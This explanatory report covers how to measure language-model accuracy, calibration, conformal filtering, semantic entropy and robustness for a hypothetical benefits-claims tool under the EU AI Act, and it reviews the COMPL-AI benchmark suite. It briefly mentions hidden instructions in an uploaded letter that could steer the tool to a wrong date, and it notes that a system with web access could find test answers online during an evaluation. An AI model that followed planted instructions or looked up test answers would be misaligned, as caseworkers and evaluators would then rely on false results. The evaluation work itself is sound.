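The mathematics requires only that the new question and the checked ones be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Random questions from the same stream meet this condition, but a new kind of question or a new version of the underlying model breaks it, so the company would have to repeat the exercise after every upgrade. The checks also have to be right. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether the reference supports a claim. If that model makes mistakes, the guarantee applies to claims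 the model would accept rather than to true claims.

The 90% is an average over all questions and all the sets of 99 answers that the company might have checked. With one particular set, the true rate could easily be between 83% and 95%. With 999 checked answers, the range narrows to about 88% to 92%. The rate can also be much lower for some claimants. If 6% of questions involve foreign-language documents and the method succeeds on only half of these, the average is still 90% if it succeeds on 92.6% of the rest.

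The main drawback is that the tool withholds content. An empty answer contains no wrong claims, so it counts as a success. Suppose each of System A's 1,000 answers consists of one claim, and the company accepts a failure rate of 15%. The method then deletes the 400 answers with 60% confidence, including 240 that were right. Of the 1,000 answers, 400 are now blank and 480 are right, so 88% contain no error and the guarantee holds. But a caseworker sees only the 600 answers that remain, and 20% of those are wrong. Reporting that at least 85% of answers contain no error would therefore be accurate but misleading.

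If the company accepts a failure rate of only 10%, the method deletes all of System A's answers, because 12% of the 1,000 are wrong despite a confidence of 90%. It also deletes all of System B's answers at either rate. The guarantee therefore holds even with poor confidence figures, but the quality of those figures determines whether any useful answers remain.

Deleting claims can also damage the rest of an answer. If the tool writes "Her job ended on 31 March, so she is eligible from 1 April" and the filter removes the date her job ended, the conclusion loses its basis. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method to chains of reasoning by keeping a claim only if the claims it depends on are also kept. This requires knowing which claims depend on which, and *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) notes that this information may be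 unavailable in practice. No version of the filter can add a missing fact, and each can create new omissions by removing true claims that seem doubtful.

### What calibration can do under the AI Act

Calibration supports both Article 13's requirement of interpretable output and the Act's requirement of human oversight, because caseworkers can use reliable confidence figures to decide which answers to check first. An ECE in the instructions for use would be nearly useless for this purpose. It would be better to tell caseworkers that System A reports 90% confidence in three fifths of its answers, and that 80% of those answers are right.

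The provider should also test calibration separately for different groups. Suppose a tool shows 90% confidence on 400 answers and 360 of them are right, so it looks perfectly calibrated. If 40 of those answers concern claimants with foreign-language documents and only 24 of the 40 are right, accuracy for these claimants is 60%, and their caseworkers would be better off without the confidence figure.

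Abstention complicates the declaration of accuracy under Article 15(3). If System A withholds its 400 doubtful answers, it gets 480 of the remaining 600 right, which is 80% of the answers it gives but 48% of all 1,000 questions. If it answered every question, it would get 72% right. The Article doesn't specify which of these figures counts as the accuracy level. As with FActScore, declining more often can raise the percentage of given answers that are right, so the provider should declare that the system got 48% of the questions right and 12% wrong, and left 40% unanswered.

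The penalty for wrong answers could help a provider set its own acceptance test. Kalai and colleagues think basing the penalty on real-world harm is impractical for general benchmarks, because the harm depends on the application and the users. That objection largely does not apply to a high-risk system, which has an intended purpose and a risk analysis. The software company could decide before the test that a wrong statement about savings loses 9 points, and an authority could then ask why it chose 9 rather than 50. Choosing the penalty is a value judgement, as is choosing how much weight to give a missed melanoma.

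However, no calibration measure can replace a minimum level of accuracy. A tool that always shows 60% confidence can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0 while getting 400 of 1,000 answers wrong. A tool that is right 99% of the time but always shows 80% confidence has an ECE of 0.19, and at worst caseworkers waste time on unnecessary checks. A standard that set only a maximum ECE of 0.05 would accept the first tool and reject the second, which makes just 10 errors in 1,000 answers.

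## Semantic entropy and disagreement between repeated answers

Asking a language model the same question several times can reveal doubtful answers, even when the model gives no confidence figure. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers differ in meaning.

### From ten answers to one number

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced the method, which has three steps:

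1. The model answers the same question several times, often ten, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, so that anyone who accepts one must accept the other.
3. The evaluator works out the probability of each group and calculates the entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

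The formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c),

where p(c) is the probability of meaning c and the sum runs over all the groups. The unit is the nat because the formula uses natural logarithms. The result is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing, and it rises as they spread over more meanings.

Suppose the benefits tool answers "When did the claimant's last job end?" ten times. Seven answers give 31 March, two give 31 May and one gives 30 April. The semantic entropy is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. If a program counted each wording separately, ten differently worded answers would have an entropy of ln 10 = 2.30 nats, even if they all gave the same date. The method therefore groups answers by meaning before calculating the entropy.

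This calculation, called discrete semantic entropy, uses the share of answers in each group, so it works even when a developer doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities. The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (probability 0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). Grouping the first two lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33.

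The researchers tested how well the measure separates right answers from wrong ones, using AUROC (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With a model from 2022, it scored 0.83 on trivia questions and 0.77 on questions about a supplied passage. But they counted an answer as right if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) later compared ROUGE with human judgements of 200 answers and found that ROUGE missed many false answers, so the two AUROC scores are less reliable than they look.

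### The *Nature* study

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes a larger test, aimed at detecting "confabulations". These are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that irrelevant details such as the random seed can change them. Six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families answered 400 questions from each of five datasets, covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Each model answered every question ten times for the entropy calculation and once more, with very little randomness, for grading. GPT-3.5 grouped the answers and GPT-4 graded them.

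The study compared semantic entropy with three other methods. One was entropy without grouping. Another, P(True), shows the model several of its own answers and measures the probability it gives to the main one being true. The third, embedding regression, trains a classifier to predict errors from the model's internal state. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) repeated the comparison on the same five datasets, and its results for one model, Gemma-7B, are remarkably close:

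| Method | Average AUROC, six models (2024) | Average AUROC, Gemma-7B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | 0.789 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 | 0.741 |
| P(True) | 0.698 | 0.656 |
| Embedding regression | 0.687 | 0.653 |

In the newer test, most of the benefit of grouping came from the biomedical questions, where it raised the AUROC from 0.678 to 0.842. On the other four datasets the gain was at most 0.03.

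Neither average necessarily applies to the benefits tool. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that contained the answers, because the models made too few errors to study when they had those passages. The tool always has the claimant's file, so its errors are more likely to come from misreading a document than from missing knowledge.

Long answers need extra steps, since two of them can agree on some points and differ on others. The method first splits a text into claims, as FActScore does. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer, and the original model answers each question three more times. The claim's score is its average entropy over the six questions. The test used GPT-4's biographies of 21 fairly obscure people, which contained 150 claims, 45 of them false. The method identified the false claims better than P(True) did, and better than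 asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. Most of its mistakes came from badly targeted questions. It also takes a lot of computation, because an answer with ten claims requires 10 × 6 × 3 = 180 further answers.

### Mixed results and cheaper variants

Other tests gave less uniform results. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.74 for semantic entropy in two sets of results. A related method, semantic density, scored slightly higher, at 0.84 and 0.76. In *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy reached 0.595, only slightly better than chance, while the paper's own detector, which combines 31 signals, reached 0.825. Researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune the old one carefully, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the software company should test semantic entropy on its own questions before relying on it.

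Sampling also takes a lot of extra computation. If caseworkers ask 100,000 questions a year, the tool has to write an extra million answers, and for each question the grouping model may have to compare up to 45 pairs in both directions. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids this by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to estimate semantic entropy from the model's internal state during a single answer. These probes also generalised to new tasks better than probes trained directly to predict errors. However, they require access to the model's internals, which a company that licenses a commercial model often doesn't have.

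### Temperature, sample size and grouping

The same tool can produce different entropies depending on how the evaluator runs the test. The most obvious setting is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. At a temperature of 0 the model always picks the most likely token, so all ten answers would be practically identical and the entropy would be 0 whether they were right or wrong. At a very high temperature, even a model that has been given the right date may answer with others. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues used 1 and did not find the method particularly sensitive to such details. Some model providers don't let customers set the temperature.

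Ten answers are also a small sample. If the model gives a different date 10% of the time, the chance that ten answers all miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, compared discrete entropies from ten answers with estimates from 100 answers and found that the smaller samples gave values that were too low on average. Ecologists have the same difficulty when they count species, since a short survey misses the rare ones. One of their solutions is to estimate how much of the population a sample covers:

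coverage = 1 − f₁/n,

where n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of meanings that occurred only once. In the example with three dates, one meaning occurred once, so the coverage is 0.9. An established correction based on this figure raises the entropy from 0.80 to about 1.00. McCabe and colleagues developed a version that was more accurate in all 20 combinations of models and datasets they tried. The established correction does nothing for ten identical answers, whose entropy remains 0.

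In the same study, estimating the number of different meanings among the answers identified wrong answers about as well as most of the more complicated methods. A count is attractive to providers because a caseworker can understand "the tool gave three different dates" much more easily than "an entropy of 0.80 nats".

The grouping model makes mistakes too. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand, 92.7% were right for the trivia questions and 95.5% for the questions about passages. A single mistake can change the entropy a lot. If the model wrongly separates one of ten identical answers from the rest, the entropy rises from 0 to 0.33. If six answers give 31 March and four give 31 May, and the model wrongly treats the dates as the same, the entropy falls from 0.67 to 0, which hides a serious disagreement.

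The rule is sometimes too strict. "31 March" entails "the end of March", but the reverse isn't true, so the rule puts the two answers in different groups. In the *Nature* study, this happened when some answers gave a full date and others gave only the year. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) describes the same problem with "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century".

*Kernel Language Entropy* (2024) replaces strict groups with degrees of similarity. If two answers have similarity s, between 0 and 1, their entropy is calculated from the probabilities (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. Two unrelated answers have an entropy of 0.69, the same as two separate groups. If "31 March" and "the end of March" have a similarity of 0.8, their entropy is only 0.33. The provider has to choose how to measure similarity, and a general-purpose measure may well give 31 March and 31 May a high score.

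### Ten identical wrong answers

The main failure of semantic entropy is that it can't detect an error the model repeats every time. Suppose the tool misreads "31 March" in a badly scanned letter as "31 May" in all ten answers. The entropy is 0, and the caseworker gets no warning. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged this limit and designed the method only for arbitrary errors.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied these repeated errors. It counted an error as self-consistent if 15 randomly sampled answers and the model's single most likely answer all had the same wrong meaning. Semantic entropy's AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied. The low figures are largely a result of the definition, because an error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy. P(True) also did worse on self-consistent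 errors, but its AUROC was still between 0.53 and 0.75.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models in the same study, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between repeated answers, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If this pattern holds for newer models, semantic entropy will miss a growing share of the errors that remain.

How often models repeat the same wrong answer depends heavily on the questions. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets nearly half of the answers that models repeated with the same meaning were wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 course participants collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions, the largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those answers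 were wrong. In a smaller check with 48 questions, the error rate among such high-agreement answers was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

These rates would probably be much lower for simple questions about a payslip. Multiple choice also inflates agreement, because models tend to favour or avoid certain letters, which free-text answers don't have. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29%, although that drop is uncertain because the test had only 48 questions.

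A second model from another developer can catch some repeated errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. Ding's results are less encouraging, because when GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. The question format may partly explain the difference, since a four-option question has only three wrong answers. For the misread letter, a second model helps only if it reads the scan itself, because it will probably give the same wrong date if it receives the same faulty text.

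### Models that reason before answering

Most of these studies used models that answer directly, while many current models write out a chain of reasoning first. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the effect of reasoning by switching it on and off in the same two Qwen3 models. For each question, the study measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers are identical:

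collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)),

where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ is how many of them give the particular answer a. If six of eight wrong answers say 31 May and two say 30 April, the index is (30 + 2)/56 = 0.57.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. So when these models were wrong, their repeated answers were more likely to agree. But reasoning also made them wrong much less often, and the share of questions they got right less than half the time fell from 37% to 14% on average. Entropy over the repeated answers remained useful, with an average AUROC between 0.83 and 0.88 for the eight models in the study. All of the study's questions had short answers that a program could match exactly, so grouping them was easier than grouping sentences about a claimant would be.

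Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared agreement between answers with the confidence that three reasoning models stated. They measured agreement as the share of answers in the largest group, a simpler relative of semantic entropy. These are some of their average AUROCs:

| Questions | Stated confidence, 1 answer | Agreement, 8 answers | Both, 2 answers | Both, 8 answers |
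|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Other science and technology | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Law | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

In the first two rows, two answers with stated confidence worked better than eight answers without it, and used a quarter of the compute. Even the best method was mediocre on the law questions, which are the closest to a caseworker's. Both studies used small or medium-sized open models, so a large commercial model could behave differently.

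### Accuracy after refusing the doubtful answers

An AUROC doesn't tell an authority what it would gain by acting on the measure. A rejection-accuracy curve does. The evaluator sorts the answers by entropy, removes the most uncertain ones step by step, and plots the accuracy of those that remain. Suppose the benefits tool gets 900 of 1,000 test questions right, with these results:

| Semantic entropy | Answers | Right | Wrong |
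|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | 665 | 35 |
| Above 0, up to 0.80 | 200 | 170 | 30 |
| Above 0.80 | 100 | 65 | 35 |

If the tool refuses the 100 most uncertain answers, its accuracy on the rest rises from 90% to 835/900, or 92.8%. If it refuses all 300 answers with any disagreement, accuracy rises to 665/700, or 95%. The curve is flat after that, because the remaining 35 errors have zero entropy and so can't be distinguished from the 665 right answers. With a perfect measure of uncertainty, the tool would reach 100% by refusing 100 answers.

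Farquhar and colleagues summarise the curve by the area under it, which they call AURAC. In this example it is about 0.944. A tool that is right 95% of the time but whose entropy does not help predict its errors would score 0.95, because its curve is flat at 95%. The area therefore depends on both the tool's accuracy and how well entropy predicts its errors, so the authority would learn more from the curve itself.

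Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, use a related score that removes this effect:

score = (area for the measure − area for random refusals) / (area for perfect refusals − area for random refusals).

Random refusals score 0 and perfect ones score 1. The researchers wrote 539 questions in three versions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers and one too vague to answer. Averaged over five models, semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the single-answer questions, 0.429 on those with several acceptable answers and 0.444 on a mix of single-answer and vague questions. All 16 methods in the study did worse on the last two sets than on the first, and stated confidence fell furthest on questions with several acceptable answers, from 0.611 to 0.262.

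The two drops have opposite causes. When a caseworker asks for one document that proves the claimant's income, the tool may be right to name a payslip, a bank statement or an employer's letter. If it names each of them a third of the time, its entropy is ln 3 = 1.10, more than in the example with three conflicting dates, although none of its answers is wrong. If the caseworker asks when "the job" ended and the claimant had two jobs, the tool may pick the same job every time and get an entropy of 0, even if the caseworker meant the other. The models in the study almost never asked what the question meant. A provider should therefore use semantic entropy mainly for questions with one right answer, such as those about dates and amounts.

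### What the number can do in law

Semantic entropy is best suited to triggering human review. To support the human oversight that the AI Act requires, a provider could have the tool send every answer above a certain entropy to a caseworker, or refuse to answer. The tool can do this even for a new claimant's question that has no reference answer. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends a similar use in medicine, as a "safety gate" among several safeguards. The other safeguards matter because an error that the model repeats consistently produces low entropy and passes the gate. Caseworkers should also see the conflicting answers, since knowing that 31 March appeared in seven answers and 31 May in two tells them what to look for in the file.

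Semantic entropy can't serve as the accuracy level that Article 15(3) requires. An average of 0.1 nats doesn't indicate how many answers are right, and a provider could lower it to almost 0 by setting the temperature to 0, without correcting any errors. It fits better with Article 15(4), on robustness, but it detects only disagreement between answers to an identical question, so it doesn't show whether a tool changes its answer when someone rewords the question.

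However, disagreement can show that a declared accuracy is too high. Suppose a supervisory authority asks a model 1,000 questions ten times each, every question has only one right answer, and the largest group of answers with the same meaning contains on average 94% of the answers to a question. Then at least 6% of the 10,000 answers are wrong, so a declared accuracy of 98% for the same questions and settings is too high. The authority needs no reference answers for this, but it must check the grouping.

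The provider needs to validate any threshold for review on answers that people have scored. With ten answers, discrete entropy can take at most 42 values, and the lowest above 0 is 0.33, which limits the choice of thresholds. In the example with 1,000 questions, a threshold of 0.80 would send 100 answers to caseworkers and catch 35 of the 100 errors. Sending every answer with any disagreement would mean 300 reviews and catch 65 errors. The provider could then declare that about 5% of the unreviewed answers are wrong, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 6.9%. The authority could weigh that error rate against the cost of 300 reviews, which it could not do with an entropy figure alone.

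As with conformal prediction, the provider would have to repeat the validation whenever the model changed. Althoubi trained a combination of six uncertainty signals, including agreement, on one family of models and applied it to another. The combination still ranked answers fairly well in most cases, but in one case its calibration error was 0.34, compared with 0.10 for a combination trained on the second family. A cut-off that caught 65 of 100 errors before an upgrade could catch far fewer afterwards, and caseworkers would have no way of noticing.

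## COMPL-AI and the measurement of robustness

Caseworkers misspell names, ask for the same fact in different ways and upload crooked scans. Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act, on robustness, covers problems like these and mentions in particular those that come from a system's "interaction with natural persons or other systems" (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

### Accidents, attacks and consistency

The Act doesn't define "errors, faults or inconsistencies". For the benefits tool, a misspelt surname could be an error, a lost connection to the document archive a fault, and two payslips with different wages an inconsistency. According to Nolte and colleagues, these are unintentional, unlike the cybersecurity threats in Article 15(5). A bad scan that turns "March" into "May" is therefore a robustness problem, while hidden instructions in a letter that produce the same wrong date are a cybersecurity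 problem.

Machine learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the AI Act does. They call resistance to attacks "adversarial robustness", so a developer that advertises a robust model may have tested only for what the AI Act calls cybersecurity. The EU's Cybersecurity Act adds to the confusion because its definition of a cyber threat includes accidents.

The required level is also unclear. Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, while Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible". Nolte and colleagues read the stricter phrase as an explanation of the looser one. The robustness duty would then be slightly stricter than the cybersecurity duty, perhaps because providers have more control over accidents than over attackers. This is plausible, but "as possible" can't mean that providers must take every possible measure, since they could always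 add another backup. Article 9 allows some remaining risk, so an authority would probably ask whether the provider left out a measure that good providers normally take.

Systems must also perform "consistently" throughout their "lifecycle", but the Act defines neither word. "Lifecycle" may mean the same as "lifetime", the word used in Article 12, or also include design and retirement. For "consistently", Nolte and colleagues point to a common measure in machine learning, the variance of a metric over time. Suppose the benefits tool scores 94%, 96%, 95% and 95% in four monthly tests, and a rival scores 99%, 91%, 99% and 91%. Both average 95%, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 0.7 points for the benefits tool and 4 points for the rival. With 1,000 new questions each month, chance alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so these scores give no evidence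 that the benefits tool changed. A tool that scored 60% every month would be more consistent than either, though much less accurate. The acceptable variance depends on the context, and Nolte and colleagues call for it to be specified in the standards and the Commission's guidelines.

Feedback loops can also reduce accuracy over time. Article 15(4) mentions them only for systems that keep learning after release, but they can occur in other systems too. If caseworkers paste the tool's answers into the claimant's file, the tool may later use its own mistakes as evidence. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of tools that don't keep learning may still have to address such loops under Article 15(1), because the loops affect accuracy.

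None of this binds the developer of the underlying model. The same paper finds no robustness duty for general-purpose models, and only a cybersecurity duty for the most powerful ones. The software company therefore can't assume that anyone has tested the model it licenses on misspelt names or bad scans.

### One question in five wordings

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that "robust" means little until someone specifies what has to stay stable, and under which changes. An EU-adopted technical report on neural networks defines robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no system can do. It is more useful to ask whether the benefits tool's answers stay right when caseworkers change their wording.

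Suppose the software company writes each of its 1,000 test questions in five ways and gets these results:

| Wording | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Full question | 760 |
| Polite request | 750 |
| Short question | 740 |
| Keywords only | 700 |
| Full question with spelling mistakes | 650 |

It can summarise them with three measures:

- Mean accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 3,600/5,000 = 72%.
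- Accuracy under the worst wording is the lowest figure for any one wording: 650/1,000 = 65%.
- The always-right share is the share of questions that the tool answers correctly in all five wordings. If there are 610 of these, it is 61%.

Suppose the tool also gets 190 questions wrong in every wording. The remaining 200 are mixed, with 3,600 − 5 × 610 = 550 right answers out of 1,000. Of the 1,400 wrong answers in the whole test, 950 come from the questions the tool always gets wrong. So about two thirds of the errors don't depend on the wording, and the tool would reach only 81% even if it got every mixed question right in every wording.

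Mean accuracy is the best estimate of how often caseworkers get a right answer, provided they use the five wordings about equally. Accuracy on the worst wording matters if particular people tend to use that wording, such as caseworkers with dyslexia. The share of questions answered correctly in all five wordings is the measure most relevant to equal treatment. If two caseworkers ask the same question in different wordings, one will get a right answer and the other a wrong one for roughly 8% to 12% of questions, depending on how the right answers are spread over the questions answered correctly in only some wordings.

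The always-right share can only fall as the company adds wordings. If the tool has a 90% chance of answering a question correctly in any given wording, and the chances are independent, it will answer correctly in all of five wordings 59% of the time and in all of 20 wordings 12% of the time. A provider that declares this figure should therefore state how many wordings it used. It should also ask some questions five times in identical words, because part of the variation may come from the model's random choice of words.

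Providers often report the drop in accuracy instead, which lets them choose a flattering measure. The benefits tool's accuracy falls by 11 points, or 14%, between the best and worst wordings, but its errors increase by 46%, from 240 to 350. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than another, and they call for research on "robustness hacking". A small drop also doesn't mean the tool is accurate, since a tool that is right 40% of the time in every wording has no drop.

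Some changes to a question should change the answer. "When did her last job end?" and "When did her last job start?" differ by one word, and a tool that gives the same date for both is not responding to what was asked. A good test therefore includes small changes of meaning that should change the answer, as well as rewordings that should not.

Recent models can still be sensitive to how someone presents a question. In Ding's small experiment, shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions made GPT-4.1 mini much less accurate. Free-text answers have no options to shuffle, so the result is only indirect evidence about the benefits tool.

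### After a model update

A new version of the model can change performance more than any rewording of the prompt. GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points lower than GPT-5 on FACTS Grounding, so a software company that switched automatically to the new version could have lost a lot of accuracy without changing its own code.

Average accuracy can stay the same even when individual answers change. Suppose the old and new versions of the benefits tool both get 950 of the 1,000 questions right, but the new version gets 30 wrong that the old one got right, and 30 right that the old one got wrong. Accuracy is still 95%, but caseworkers who learned to trust the tool on a certain kind of question may now be relying on it where it fails. If most of the 30 new errors concern savings, the update has made the tool more dangerous. The company can find these errors only if it keeps the old answers and compares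 them with the new ones question by question.

It is unclear whether such an update would breach the duty to perform "consistently". It would not under the variance reading, because the average stayed the same. An authority that cared about serious errors would probably disagree. The company could reduce this risk by setting a limit on new serious errors before each update.

### How COMPL-AI turned the Act into benchmarks

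Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) went beyond a rewording test in *COMPL-AI Framework*. They went through the whole Act, translated its provisions into technical requirements for language models, and matched public benchmarks to the requirements they could measure. They work at ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian research institute INSAIT and the Swiss software company LatticeFlow AI. At the launch, a Commission spokesperson welcomed the "study and AI model evaluation platform", according to Tech Monitor, but this was not an official endorsement of its results.

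The suite follows six ethical principles from the Act's preamble, such as transparency and "technical robustness and safety". Each leads to one or more requirements, except human oversight, which the researchers thought imposed no technical requirement on the model itself. They found no adequate benchmark for some requirements, including explainability.

COMPL-AI has no requirement called "accuracy". The Act's duty to declare accuracy appears under "capabilities, performance, and limitations", and calibration appears under "interpretability". The developers have since started renewing the suite, and the project page, ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI*, lists the newer tests:

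| Requirement | Tests in 2024 | Tests in the renewed suite |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities, performance, and limitations | MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, HumanEval | MMLU-Pro, ARC, AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-bench Verified and three others |
| Interpretability | Calibration on TriviaQA and BIG-Bench | The same two |
| Robustness and predictability | Altered MMLU questions, BoolQ and IMDB contrast sets, monotonicity, self-consistency | Altered MMLU-Pro questions, the same contrast sets, forecast consistency, self-consistency |

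Most of the capability tests are exams in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics or programming. None involves answering questions from a claimant's file.

COMPL-AI tests calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which it calculates from the model's own assessment of its answers on TriviaQA and from the model's internal scores for the options on BIG-Bench. It bases these tests on Article 13, which is reasonable, but a model can have a perfect ECE and still help nobody, as with System B.

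COMPL-AI's robustness tests include altered MMLU questions, which contain dialect, spelling errors or paraphrases but keep the same right answer. They also include contrast sets, which make subtle but crucial changes to a passage or film review that the model has to notice. Monotonicity tests check whether related estimates are in a logical order. For example, an event can't be more likely to happen by 2028 than by 2030. The self-consistency test checks whether the model contradicts itself.

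Guldimann and colleagues apply the robustness requirement both to high-risk systems and to general-purpose models with systemic risk, because Article 55 requires developers of such models to conduct adversarial testing. Nolte and colleagues hold instead that these models have no robustness duty. They seem to have the better argument, since adversarial testing is about deliberate attacks rather than spelling mistakes.

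### What the 12 models scored

The researchers converted every benchmark result to a number between 0 and 1, with higher being better. They then took simple averages, from benchmarks to requirements, from requirements to principles, and from principles to an overall score. These are some of the results for individual requirements:

| Model | Capabilities | Calibration | Robustness | Resilience to attacks |
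|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.89 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.91 | – | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Yi-34B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

All 12 models are long obsolete, so the scores are only of historical interest. The researchers also could not run every benchmark on the three closed models, and they copied a few of those models' results from the developers' reports or public evaluations.

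Smaller and older models were clearly less robust. The paper also warns developers that focusing on capabilities is not enough, and gives Qwen1.5-72B's poor calibration as an example. The published scores support this warning more for fairness than for robustness. Across the 12 models, the correlation between capabilities and robustness is about 0.78, so more capable models were generally more robust. The correlation between capabilities and fairness is about −0.3, which with 12 models is indistinguishable from no relationship.

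Guldimann and colleagues also concluded that none of the models complied with the Act, mainly because their developers published too little about training and data, and that nobody could therefore build a high-risk system on them. That goes too far, because Article 53 did not yet apply in 2024 and requires developers to give evaluation results to authorities on request, not to publish them. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that developers might be able to show better compliance with information they had kept private.

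### Problems with the average

COMPL-AI uses simple averages on the grounds that the Act never ranks its requirements. That is a good reason not to invent weights, but it doesn't justify averaging. If every duty is equally binding, a system has to meet each of them, and a high score on one can't make up for failure on another. Mistral-7B scored only 0.40 on technical robustness and safety but 0.72 overall, largely because it scored 0.99 on privacy and data governance and 0.98 on societal and environmental well-being.

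Averages also depend on how the researchers grouped the tests. GPT-4 Turbo's overall score is 0.84 when averaged across principles and 0.81 when averaged directly across requirements. The choice of method can change the ranking a buyer might rely on. Yi-34B scores higher than Mixtral-8x7B when averaged across principles (0.75 to 0.74) but lower when averaged across requirements (0.68 to 0.69).

All 12 models got a perfect score for protecting personal data, which the researchers attribute to the test because it could not detect memorised data in any model. All 12 also scored at least 0.96 for avoiding toxic content, which the researchers attribute to the models' training. Both explanations may well be right, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether a model is good or a test is too easy.

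Saturation, where nearly all models score close to the maximum, causes a similar problem. If two models get 980 and 990 of 1,000 questions right, a few mistakes in the reference answers could account for much of the difference. The project page lists saturation and contamination as reasons for the renewal. It also warns against comparing old and new scores, even on the same benchmark. One reason is that the suite now grades the full text of answers to multiple-choice questions instead of the model's internal scores for the options.

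Contamination means a model has already seen the test. If it has memorised 20% of the questions and is right on 70% of the others, it scores 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%, which overstates its ability by six points. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, methods for detecting memorised tests remain noisy and contested. The survey also describes a newer form of contamination, in which a system with web access finds the answers online during the test. It recommends tests created after the model's training data ends.

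The renewed suite follows this advice only in part. AIME 2025, for example, uses problems from a public mathematics competition, so models trained later may well have seen them. The two contrast sets date from 2020 or earlier. Rewording the questions offers some protection, because a model that has memorised the original wording may fail on a new one. An unusually large drop in score between the two versions is also a hint of contamination. The benefits tool's own test is safer because its questions and files have never been public, but the software company can still spoil it by using the same 1,000 questions to improve the tool.

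### From a model's score to a tool in use

COMPL-AI tests a model by itself, as Guldimann and colleagues make clear, while Article 15 regulates the whole system, which can be fragile even if its model is robust. Suppose the benefits tool's search function finds the right document for 95% of correctly spelt questions but only 80% of misspelt ones. Suppose also that the model answers 97% of questions correctly when it has the right document, however they are spelt, and none otherwise. Misspellings then cut the tool's accuracy from 92% to 78%, although they don't make the model itself less accurate. A tool can also be more robust than its model if a simple spelling corrector fixes words that would confuse the model.

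Nolte and colleagues interpret the Act as requiring providers to assess each component separately and then combine the results. Separate assessments help to find the weak component, but a combined figure can miss interactions between components, so a test of the complete tool is still necessary.

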